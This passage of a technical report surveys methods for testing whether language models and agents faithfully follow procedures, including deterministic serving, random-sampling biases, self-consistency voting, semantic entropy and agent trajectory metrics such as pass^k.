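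Serving software can remove this noise, but doing so slows it down. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed deterministic output, the whole group slowed from 931 tokens per second to about 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed, recalculates it in blocks of fixed size and goes back whenever a token doesn't match. It reached 911 tokens per second in the same test.

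Deterministic modes don't always produce identical results, either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete sets of raw scores while varying the batch, how the server divided the prompt, and the reuse of stored calculations. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, passed most tests with Llama 3.1 8B, but with Gemma 3 4B every configuration produced some mismatches in every type of test. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was faster than vLLM's deterministic modes on long sessions but slower than SGLang's and than either program's normal mode.

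Most testers who look for guesses don't need deterministic serving, because sampling at temperature 1 produces far more variation than rounding does. Deterministic serving is more useful for finding out where a difference came from. If two runs use the same seed, the same frozen context and a deterministic engine, any remaining difference must come from the tools or the environment. Determinism doesn't guarantee good output, since an engine that always returned zeros would also be deterministic, as Qin and colleagues point out.

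### Unclear instructions

Ambiguous instructions, like the rounding rules discussed earlier, also make faithful runs differ. One of the computer-use tasks was to make Times New Roman the default font. The agent changed the default in the open document, but the grading script checked the word processor's global settings. Another task was to add a "note" to a slide, which could mean a comment or a speaker note.

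Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied randomness, ambiguity and planning in separate experiments. They used 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and ran each task three times per condition. A script scores the final state of the computer, so the results measure success, not whether the agent followed a procedure. Outcomes varied widely to begin with. Over ten runs of each task, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but every time on only about 36%.

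The table gives the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 and a fixed order of addition | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions, then a plan based on earlier runs | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% |
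| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% |

Removing randomness helped two of the small models and hurt the third. Their results still varied between runs. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 29% of individual runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 17% of tasks. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop environment, where a window may open a moment later in one run than in another.

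The planning results are hard to interpret because the plans both made the runs more alike and contained information about what works. The researchers built each plan from earlier runs, using the correct scores to tell successes from failures. They suspect Claude did worse because it often solves tasks with code, and the software that reviewed its runs had difficulty detecting the code's effects.

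Clearer instructions brought the largest gain, 12 points for GPT-5, but they mostly made the agents succeed more often and had a modest effect on consistency. A task that goes from three failures to three successes raises the number in the table without changing the spread between runs. Only tasks with mixed results create a gap between the average success rate and the share of tasks with three successes. With clearer instructions, that gap narrowed from 12.2 to 10.5 points for GPT-5 and from 9.0 to 5.8 for Claude, but widened from 15.1 to 17.3 for Kimi.

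Part of the gain also came from telling the agents what the scoring script would accept. GPT-5 wrote the clarifications after reading the script's code. One task unambiguously asked for five addresses, but the faulty script accepted only three. The clarified version asked for three, and success went from none of three runs to all three.

### Clarify and rerun

A tester can use the same idea to test a written procedure. The tester finds the first step where the runs differ, rewrites that step to have only one reasonable meaning, and repeats the runs with everything else unchanged.

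Suppose a procedure for calculating a fee ends with "round to the nearest euro", and the exact amount is 412.50. Six of ten runs return 412 and four return 413. The tester adds "round halves up", and all ten new runs return 413. If the added words had made no difference, the chance of ten 413s would be 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so the unclear rule almost certainly caused the split. If some new runs had still returned 412, they would have departed from the clarified procedure. If the original answers had been scattered between 380 and 440, the rounding rule couldn't have been the main cause of the spread.

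The person who rewrites the step should work from the intended procedure, not from the expected answer. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had to correct 25 of their 361 clarified instructions by hand. Twenty of the 25 made the task impossible, including one that told the agent to darken an image the user wanted brighter. The other five made it trivial, for example by including the web address the agent was supposed to find.

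New wording can also change answers by itself. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that OpenAI's older model GPT-4o varied its answers to survey questions much more when they changed the phrasing and the order of the options, though not when they changed only spacing, punctuation and the opening words. A careful tester therefore adds a third set of runs that reword the step but leave it just as unclear. If the spread shrinks there too, the tester cannot attribute the change to the clarification.

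### Procedures that require chance

Some procedures include a random step, such as picking 20 invoices for an audit or assigning patients to groups by coin flip. Runs that follow such a procedure should differ, so too little variation suggests that the model may not have followed it.

Language models are bad at choosing at random. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flip a coin in 200 separate calls at temperature 1, and it answered heads in 85% of them. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When the range was 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls. When they forbade 42, it chose 37 most often. Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also each favored one number.

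The model also failed when the prompt stated the probabilities. Told to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. With the probabilities swapped, it answered B in all 200. It had evidently read the instruction, but it took what this report calls a shortcut, using the probabilities to pick the likelier option instead of drawing between the two.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. For a 70/30 split, A's raw score should exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The actual gap was 14.75, which gives B a probability of about one in 2.5 million at temperature 1. Reducing the odds to 70/30 would take a temperature of 14.75/0.85, or about 17, but the maximum for this model is 2. Across the distributions tested, the gap between the top two options ranged from 3.75 to more than 16, so each would need a different temperature. Without the instruction about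 probabilities, the gap between A and B was only 6.5, so asking for a 70/30 split made the model less random.

These results also weaken the assumption that guesses vary between runs. Nothing in a prompt for a random number from 1 to 10 favors 7 over 3, yet five calls would all return 7 about 86% of the time. A model that fills a gap in a procedure with a number it tends to produce can be as consistent across reruns as one that calculated the number.

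Several groups have tried to make models draw with the intended probabilities. Jang and colleagues tested seven changes to the prompt, including showing the model examples of correct draws and telling it about its own bias. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended probabilities. The error averaged 0.52 across five tasks with the plain prompt and was still 0.43 with the best change.

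One of the seven prompts gave the model a proper sampling method, which was to think of a number u between 0 and 1, then answer A if u was below 0.7 and B otherwise. This failed because the model's values of u for that task all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so applying the rule perfectly would always give A. Every visible step would look correct to someone reading the working, and only repeated runs would reveal that the draw wasn't random.

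*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) used an outside source of randomness. A program flips a fair coin and shows the result to the model, which accepts or rejects it with probabilities chosen so that the accepted results match the target. For a 70/30 coin, the model should always accept the likelier side and accept the other 43% of the time. Over 101 coins with different biases, this cut the average error of Llama 3.1 70B from about 20 percentage points to 6. Some error remains, probably because the model still has to make a random decision. Asking for longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

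Training can change the scores themselves. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained a small model on groups of its own runs, rewarding outcomes that were too rare and penalizing those that were too common. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times too high. The best method they tried without training removed only 19% of the error.

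The reliable solution is to make the random draw outside the model. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o state the probabilities and used ordinary software to sample from them, the average error fell to 0.03. A procedure with a random step should therefore require the agent to call a random-number tool, and the tester should check the log for that call.

Reruns can then test the two parts separately. For the random step, each run makes a new draw, and the tester checks that the results vary as they should. Ten fair coin flips all land on the same side only 0.2% of the time, so ten identical results would be strong evidence of a fault. A bias like GPT-4o's is harder to catch, since a coin that lands heads 85% of the time gives ten heads in a row only about 20% of the time. For the remaining steps, the tester gives every run the same draw, such as the same 20 invoices. There is then one correct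 result again, so if two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

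## Comparing final answers: voting, consistency checks and semantic entropy

After running a task ten times, the tester needs to measure how much the ten answers disagree. The simplest methods count identical answers. More elaborate methods first group answers that have the same meaning, which matters when the output is a sentence or a page instead of a number. Researchers have tested all of these methods on how well they predict wrong answers, not on how well they detect a skipped procedure.

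### Exact match and the agreement rate

For a number, a label or a multiple-choice letter, three steps are enough:

1. Extract the final answer from each run.
2. Convert the answers to a standard form, so that "8", "8.0" and "S7 = 8" count as the same.
3. Divide the count of the most common answer by the number of runs.

The resulting fraction is the agreement rate, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses as a confidence score. Calculating it takes almost no computation beyond the runs themselves and requires no second model, which might misjudge whether two answers match.

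Most of the mistakes happen in step 2. If the rule strips too little, harmless formatting differences look like disagreement. If it rounds to whole numbers, it hides the difference between answers of 412.50 and 412. Runs without a readable answer should form their own group, because models often stop early on long procedures, and dropping those runs would make the model look more consistent than it is.

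### Self-consistency: taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used repeated runs to make models more accurate. The prompt contains a question and a few worked examples that show reasoning before the answer. The model answers the question many times at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and a program extracts the final answers and picks the most common one. They called the method self-consistency, which is a little confusing because a vote can't correct a self-consistent error, where the model gives the same wrong answer across runs.

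One of their math problems describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks how far apart the stops are. When Google's model PaLM-540B always picked the likeliest next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled outputs gave the correct answer, 25. In one, the model subtracted both distances from 60. In the other, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

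Voting works when correct runs give the same answer and wrong runs rarely agree with each other. A faithful model gets the earlier 200-step procedure right in 37% of runs. If no two wrong runs give the same answer, the right answer wins a ten-run vote whenever it appears at least twice, which happens about 93% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, voting over 40 outputs raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten outputs usually give most of the improvement.

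The winning answer's share of the votes, or agreement rate, also serves as a confidence score. Wang and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole output, adjusted for length, gave 74.1% accuracy, about the same as a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its outputs.

However, voting has a basic limitation as a test of whether a model followed a procedure, because it counts runs as agreeing whenever their answers match, even if their methods differ. If someone had prescribed the first of the two correct methods for the bike problem, the second run would have departed from it, but the vote would still have been unanimous.

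Another experiment shows that voting depends little on sound reasoning. The researchers replaced the numbers in the reasoning of the worked examples with random ones but kept the correct final answers. With a single output, the accuracy of LaMDA-137B, another Google model, fell from 17.1% to 14.9%. Voting over 40 outputs raised it to 23.4%, even with the altered examples.

### SelfCheckGPT: checking one sentence at a time

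A vote needs short answers that can match. For longer texts, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, check each sentence of one response against other responses to the same prompt. The steps are:

1. Generate the main response at temperature 0.
2. Generate N more responses at temperature 1. Their main experiments use N = 20.
3. For each sentence in the main response and each of the N samples, ask a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5.
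4. Average the N scores. If 14 of 20 samples support a sentence and 6 don't, it scores 0.3.

The paper also tests four other comparisons for step 3 that are older or need less computation. One uses a small model trained to detect contradictions. Another looks for the word in the sentence that appears least often across the samples.

To test the method, the researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labeled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. They scored how well each measure found the false sentences using the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would score 73%, the share of sentences that were false. The version that prompts a language model scored 93%, the contradiction detector 92.5% and the rare-word count 86%. The best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5%.

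The average passage had eight sentences, so checking each sentence against 20 samples takes 160 calls to the judging model. Using four samples instead lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. The correlation was 0.86 when the method compared sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, so a trusted reference is still better when there is one.

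When a written procedure produces a long report, the sentence scores can show where the report becomes unstable. A judge that checks whether a sample *supports* a sentence will probably return "no" if the sample merely omits the point. The contradiction detector excludes neutral cases and weighs only contradiction against support, so it suits reports where the procedure doesn't specify how much detail to include.

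### How semantic entropy works

Exact matching also fails when each answer is a short sentence. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) imagine a model that, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). A measure that counts the first two as different answers makes the model look much less certain than it is.

They solve this by computing the entropy over meanings. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, from zero when one outcome is certain to its highest value when all outcomes are equally likely. In the Paris example, it is 0.94 for the three wordings but 0.33 for the two meanings.

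Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined the method in the journal *Nature*. It has four steps:

1. Sample M answers to the same question. The main experiments use ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Estimate the probability p(c) of each group c.
4. Compute the semantic entropy, SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

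Step 2 uses an entailment test, which checks whether one text implies another. Either a small model trained for this purpose or a general language model restricted to replying "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" can run it. The test has to run in both directions. "The claim is void because it arrived late" implies "the claim is void", but the second doesn't imply the first, so the two answers belong in separate groups. The test also has to include the question with each answer, since "Paris" on its own doesn't assert anything.

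The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and stops at the first match. If ten answers end up in groups of six, three and one, this takes between 12 and 22 comparisons, depending on the order of the answers, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

There are two ways to do step 3. The standard version multiplies the token probabilities in each answer to get the answer's probability, adjusted for length. It then adds up these probabilities within each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The discrete version uses only the share of answers in each group, so it works with services that don't provide token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

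Suppose a procedure tells a model to read a complaint and name the first contract clause that the seller broke. Of ten runs, six name the delivery deadline in various wordings, three name the packaging clause and one finds no breach. The discrete version gives

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is −1 × ln 1 = 0 if all ten runs name the same clause, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each names a different one.

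The next table compares the entropy with the agreement rate for several patterns of ten answers.

| Group sizes | Agreement rate | Semantic entropy | Answers that appear once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 | 1 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.23 | 4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 40% | 1.28 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 1.75 | 6 |

Entropy distinguishes patterns that have the same agreement rate, but the model that followed the procedure doesn't always have the lower entropy. The last two rows correspond to the guesser described earlier and the faithful model that slips during a 200-step procedure. The faithful model has the higher entropy because its slips produce a wider spread of answers than the guesses do.

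### The experiments in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect confabulations, their term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. A confabulation is close to a guess as defined earlier, except that a guess can also be right.

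The researchers used 400 test questions from each of five sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary math problems). They gave the questions to six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study.

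For each question, the model gave one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked against a reference answer. It then gave ten more at temperature 1 for the entropy calculation, with GPT-3.5 as the entailment judge. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC for predicting wrong answers was:

| Method | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of equal meaning | 0.790 |
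| P(True) | The model sees its sampled answers and judges whether its main answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier, trained on questions with known answers, reads the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Even semantic entropy rates the wrong answer as more reliable in about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers. Some of these failures occur because the model repeats the same error. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B wrote three programs with the same mistake, so the entropy was zero.

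Since these repeated errors lower the AUROC, the researchers regard it as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations make up a large part of the errors. That was true of models from 2023, but it may not hold for stronger ones. The earlier results on generated code suggest that it doesn't, since disagreement exposed only 28% of the flawed HumanEval tasks for Claude 4 Sonnet.

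Counting distinct answers is much simpler than computing semantic entropy and can work almost as well. In the original experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter model OPT gave an average of 3.9 distinct answers in ten runs when it was wrong about a TriviaQA question and 1.9 when it was right. The count had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the model reads a passage before answering (0.66 compared with 0.77). Most CoQA questions produced only one or two distinct answers, so the count could not distinguish a 9–1 split from a 5–5 split.

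### Later variants

Later researchers have each tried to fix one part of the method. Kernel language entropy avoids the all-or-nothing decision about whether two answers match. As *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the program draws a graph of the answers, weights each pair by whether both answers imply each other, only one implies the other, or neither does, and then computes an entropy for the whole graph. "The claim is void" and "the claim is void because it arrived late" therefore count as partly alike instead of entirely different.

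According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), repeated sampling multiplies the computation for a query by five to ten, while a semantic entropy probe estimates the entropy from the model's internal state in a single pass. Users of most commercial services don't have access to that state. A probe that learns to predict semantic entropy will also probably miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

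A third group of variants deals with small samples. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) cites evidence that both the standard and the discrete estimates come out too low. For example, the earlier 40/30/20/10 guesser has a true entropy of 1.28 nats, but with five runs the discrete estimate averages only 0.93, because the runs often miss the rarer answers. With ten runs, it averages 1.11. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate instead. With seven samples, it scored one or two hundredths higher than a histogram-based estimate on three question sets.

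One of the corrections in *SENECA* (2026) starts from the Good–Turing estimate, a classic way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The probability that the next observation will be new is estimated as the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. For ten observations in groups of six, three and one, that is 1/10.

This share also quantifies the earlier contrast between repeated and scattered minority answers. The share is 10% for the guesser and 60% for the faithful model in the last two rows of the entropy table. With only ten runs, the share is a rough guide.

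### Tests on reasoning models

The first semantic entropy experiments used models that answered in a sentence or two. Reasoning models write long working first, and standard semantic entropy has done badly on some of them. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) sampled five outputs per question at temperature 1. One of their four question sets, HotpotQA, requires a model to combine facts from several articles. On HotpotQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.56 for the five reasoning models on which they could compute it, barely better than chance. It had an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model told to think step by step. The AUROC for reasoning models was higher on SQuAD, from 0.64 to 0.80.

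However, the answers did contain a usable signal. SINdex groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and gives less weight to groups whose members match only loosely. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was between 0.74 and 0.78 for the same five models. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in how standard semantic entropy groups and weights the answers, not in the reruns.

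Wang, Su and colleagues also compared the reasoning. In one of their examples, three of four final answers mention New York City, but the reasoning behind them diverges and includes unsupported claims. They trained a small model to extract the key steps from each run, then checked whether the steps in the main run contradicted those in the other runs. This check alone reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80 on HotpotQA. A comparison of the raw reasoning reached only 0.58 to 0.66, probably because raw reasoning includes false starts and ideas the model later dropped. A combination of answer spread, step contradictions and two other signals did best, at 0.78 to 0.81.

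Comparing steps comes closer to testing a method than comparing answers does, but these experiments still labelled factual errors. The check also looks for contradictions, and two methods can differ without contradicting each other, so the two correct solutions to the bike problem would pass.

Long outputs also make the comparison slow. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that computing semantic entropy can take up to two hours for an input of 1,014 tokens. It also reports cases in which false reasoning had lower entropy than correct reasoning.

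In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested the plain agreement rate on three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They generated ten runs per question on 17 tasks and compared agreement with stated confidence, a number from 1 to 100 that the model gives with its answer. The table shows the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

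| Subject | Agreement, 2 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Stated confidence, 1 run | Both signals, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.749 |

With two runs, the agreement rate can only be 50% or 100%, so many answers tie. Stated confidence breaks these ties, which helps explain why averaging agreement and stated confidence over two runs beat using either one alone over eight.

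For gpt-oss-20b, agreement was a weaker signal at high reasoning effort than at low effort, even with the same total number of tokens. Del and colleagues suggest that during a long chain of reasoning, the model may already consider and reject alternatives that would otherwise appear as different answers in separate runs. The strength of the signal also varied a lot by task. On GSM8K, going from two runs to eight raised the AUROC of agreement for Qwen3-30B-A3B only from 0.57 to 0.60, as expected if the model repeats most of its remaining errors across runs. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, agreement between two runs had an average AUROC of 0.83 across the three models.

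Stated confidence is harder to use than agreement for checking whether a model followed a procedure. When prompted, the model reports how certain it is of its answer, but a model that returns x in the opening task can be certain and correct without following the steps. Neither research team tested the strongest commercial models, which make fewer errors and may differ in how often those errors vary or repeat.

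### When the comparison itself is wrong

Any method that groups answers by meaning can merge different answers or split equivalent ones. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured both faults on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. When they changed only the key fact in a correct answer, a general-purpose embedding model still gave the two versions an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. An entailment model made the opposite mistake, giving an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence.

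Kuhn and colleagues had found the entailment test 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA when they checked 300 of their own model's answers by hand. This is compatible with Hoche and colleagues' results, because Hoche and colleagues chose difficult pairs. But a reasoning model that sometimes adds an explanation to its answer and sometimes doesn't will produce many difficult pairs.

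Either fault can change the result considerably. Splitting ten equivalent answers into two groups of five raises the entropy from 0 to 0.69 nats. Merging the two largest groups in the complaint example lowers it from 0.90 to 0.33 nats.

Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on a model's own answers to factual questions. They taught it to place two correct answers to the same question close together and a correct and an incorrect answer far apart. Substituting it into existing methods improved 120 of 126 results, and its best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest baseline. It also processes each answer once instead of comparing pairs. However, its training included no pairs of differing wrong answers, and a tester needs to tell such answers apart to know whether guesses repeat or scatter.

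The right grouping sometimes depends on context. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers say that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998 and others say 1 October 1998. The entailment test separates them, because the date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the date, so the model looks uncertain when it isn't. Accepting implication in one direction would group them together, but "1998" would then match both "1 October 1998" and "2 October 1998". Those dates contradict each other, so the groups would depend on which answer came first.

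A written procedure can avoid much of this by prescribing the form of the output. If it requires a date as year, month and day, or a clause number instead of a description, exact match is enough. The tester then needs the entailment test only for parts that have to be free text.

### Long answers that mix stable and unstable claims

Two long reports almost never agree on everything, so grouping whole reports would usually put each in its own group. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this in a separate experiment, in which GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A program split the biographies into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. Regenerating each sentence didn't work, because the new sentence might be about the person's family when the old one was about their job.

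For each claim in a biography, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times without seeing the claim. The program computed the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. This method beat both asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true and a version of P(True). It requires 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography. The researchers say that most errors came from questions that missed the point of the claim.

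When the task is a procedure, the tester already knows which questions each report should answer. A report on the opening task should state S3, S4, S5, S6 and S7, so the tester can extract each value from every run and compute a separate score for each. If ten runs agree on S3 and S4 but give four different values for S5, the runs first diverge at the third step. A single score for the whole report would show only that the reports differ.

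### What a high score justifies

High semantic entropy is a good reason to check an answer to a factual question before relying on it. If a procedure allows only one output and the answers have been grouped correctly, a high score also proves that some runs are wrong. Concluding that the model skipped the procedure is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments recorded whether a model had followed one.

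The cause of the variation also differs. A model that invents details of an obscure person's life lacks the facts. In the opening task, the prompt supplies both numbers and every step, so missing knowledge can't explain why the answers differ. An AUROC measured on trivia questions is therefore weak evidence of how well the same score would detect skipped steps.

The extrapolation is most reasonable for short procedures with clear steps and a low slip rate. If a faithful model gets a ten-step calculation right in 95% of runs, then ten runs will produce at least nine correct answers about 91% of the time, for an entropy of 0.33 or less. A score of 0.90, from answers in groups of six, three and one, would be very surprising from such a model, so a guess or an unclear step is a more likely explanation. For the 200-step procedure, a faithful model typically scores around 1.75, so 0.90 would be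 lower than expected.

Instead of extrapolating, testers can also measure how well entropy predicts whether a model followed a procedure. They need a few dozen tasks on which they can see the method directly, for instance because the procedure requires a calculator call at each step and the log records it. They label each task by whether the model made the required calls, compute the entropy of its final answers, and calculate the AUROC of entropy against those labels. The result applies only to that model and that kind of procedure.

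## Comparing the steps an agent took

An agent's *trajectory* is the ordered list of actions or tool calls it makes during a run, such as searching a database or sending an email. The trajectory often shows which route the agent took, whereas the final answer can't, as with the two correct solutions to the bike problem.

Suppose a shop has a five-step procedure for returned goods: look up the order, read the refund policy for the product, calculate the amount, issue the refund and email the customer. The table shows two made-up runs for a customer who returned an €80 pair of shoes. The brackets contain the arguments, which are the values the agent passes to each tool.

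| Call | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order (order: 512) | Look up order (order: 512) |
| 2 | Read policy (product: shoes) | Calculate (sum: 0.9 × 80) |
| 3 | Calculate (sum: 80 × 0.9) | Issue refund (order: 512, amount: 72) |
| 4 | Issue refund (order: 512, amount: 72) | Send email (to: Ana, text: "€72 is on its way") |
| 5 | Send email (to: Ana, text: "We have refunded €72") | |

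The agent refunded €72 in both runs, but in run B it never read the policy. It got the 90% refund rate some other way, perhaps by guessing correctly.

The log is also incomplete evidence of how the agent did the task. It doesn't show whether the agent used the policy it read in run A, and it omits any step an agent does in its reasoning without calling a tool.

### Measuring how far two runs differ

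The *edit distance* between two sequences of tools is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Deleting "read policy" turns run A into run B, so the distance is 1. Dividing by the length of the longer run gives 1/5, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.8.

*Set overlap* ignores order and repetition. It is the number of tools both runs used divided by the number at least one run used, which here is 4/5, or 0.8.

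A third measure compares how often each run used each tool. Every tool accounts for 20% of the calls in run A. In run B, four tools account for 25% each and the policy tool for none. The usual way to compare such frequencies is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

Here p and q are the two sets of frequencies, m is their average, and H is entropy with logarithms to base 2. The divergence is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for runs with no tools in common. For runs A and B it is 2.27 − (2.32 + 2.00)/2 = 0.11, which gives a consistency of 0.89.

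*Argument overlap* is the number of arguments with the same name and value in both calls, divided by the number of distinct arguments across the two calls. The result depends heavily on how the tester pairs the calls. Pairing them by position gives 1 for the first pair and 0 for the next three, where the paired calls use different tools, so the average is 0.25. Pairing them by tool gives 1 for the order lookup, 1 for the refund, 0 for the calculation and 1/3 for the email, so the average is 0.58. The calculation scores 0 only because "80 × 0.9" and "0.9 × 80" are different text.

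The *first point of divergence* is call 2. This is often the most useful result, because it shows the tester which step to reread or rewrite.

With more than two runs, the tester averages each measure over all pairs of runs. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) count calls with equivalent effects as the same, which would fix the problem with the calculation. Their measure gives each pair of actions a distance of 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise, and it gives later steps less weight. It still pairs actions by position, so skipping one step misaligns all the later ones.

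### Counting successes over several runs

Other measures record only whether each run succeeded. The best known, pass^k, is the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the probability that at least one does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the estimates for n runs with c successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

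C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the shop's agent refunds the right amount in four of five runs. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, and four of them exclude the failed run, so pass^3 is 40%. Every choice of three includes a successful run, so pass@3 is 100%. Both formulas assume independent runs, so the tester has to reset the shop's database after each refund.

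The measure comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks when it had one attempt, but 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have succeeded eight times in a row on about 2% of them (0.61⁸). It must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

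An agent can have a small gap between pass^k and pass@k because it consistently fails. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in all three attempts on 31% of one group of 48 tasks, and in at least one attempt on 54%. On another group of 18 tasks, both figures were zero.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure that separates consistency from success. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the outcome consistency is

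(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 when all runs have the same outcome and 0 when half succeed. With four successes in five runs, it is 0.6² = 0.36. The score also equals 2a − 1, where a is the probability that two independent runs have the same outcome. In this example, a is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

An agent that fails every time has p = 0 and therefore a perfect score of 1. The measure is designed this way to distinguish agents with the same accuracy. If two agents each succeed in 60% of runs, one that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04 in the long run. With only five runs per task, chance raises the second agent's average score to about 0.23, so small samples inflate low scores.

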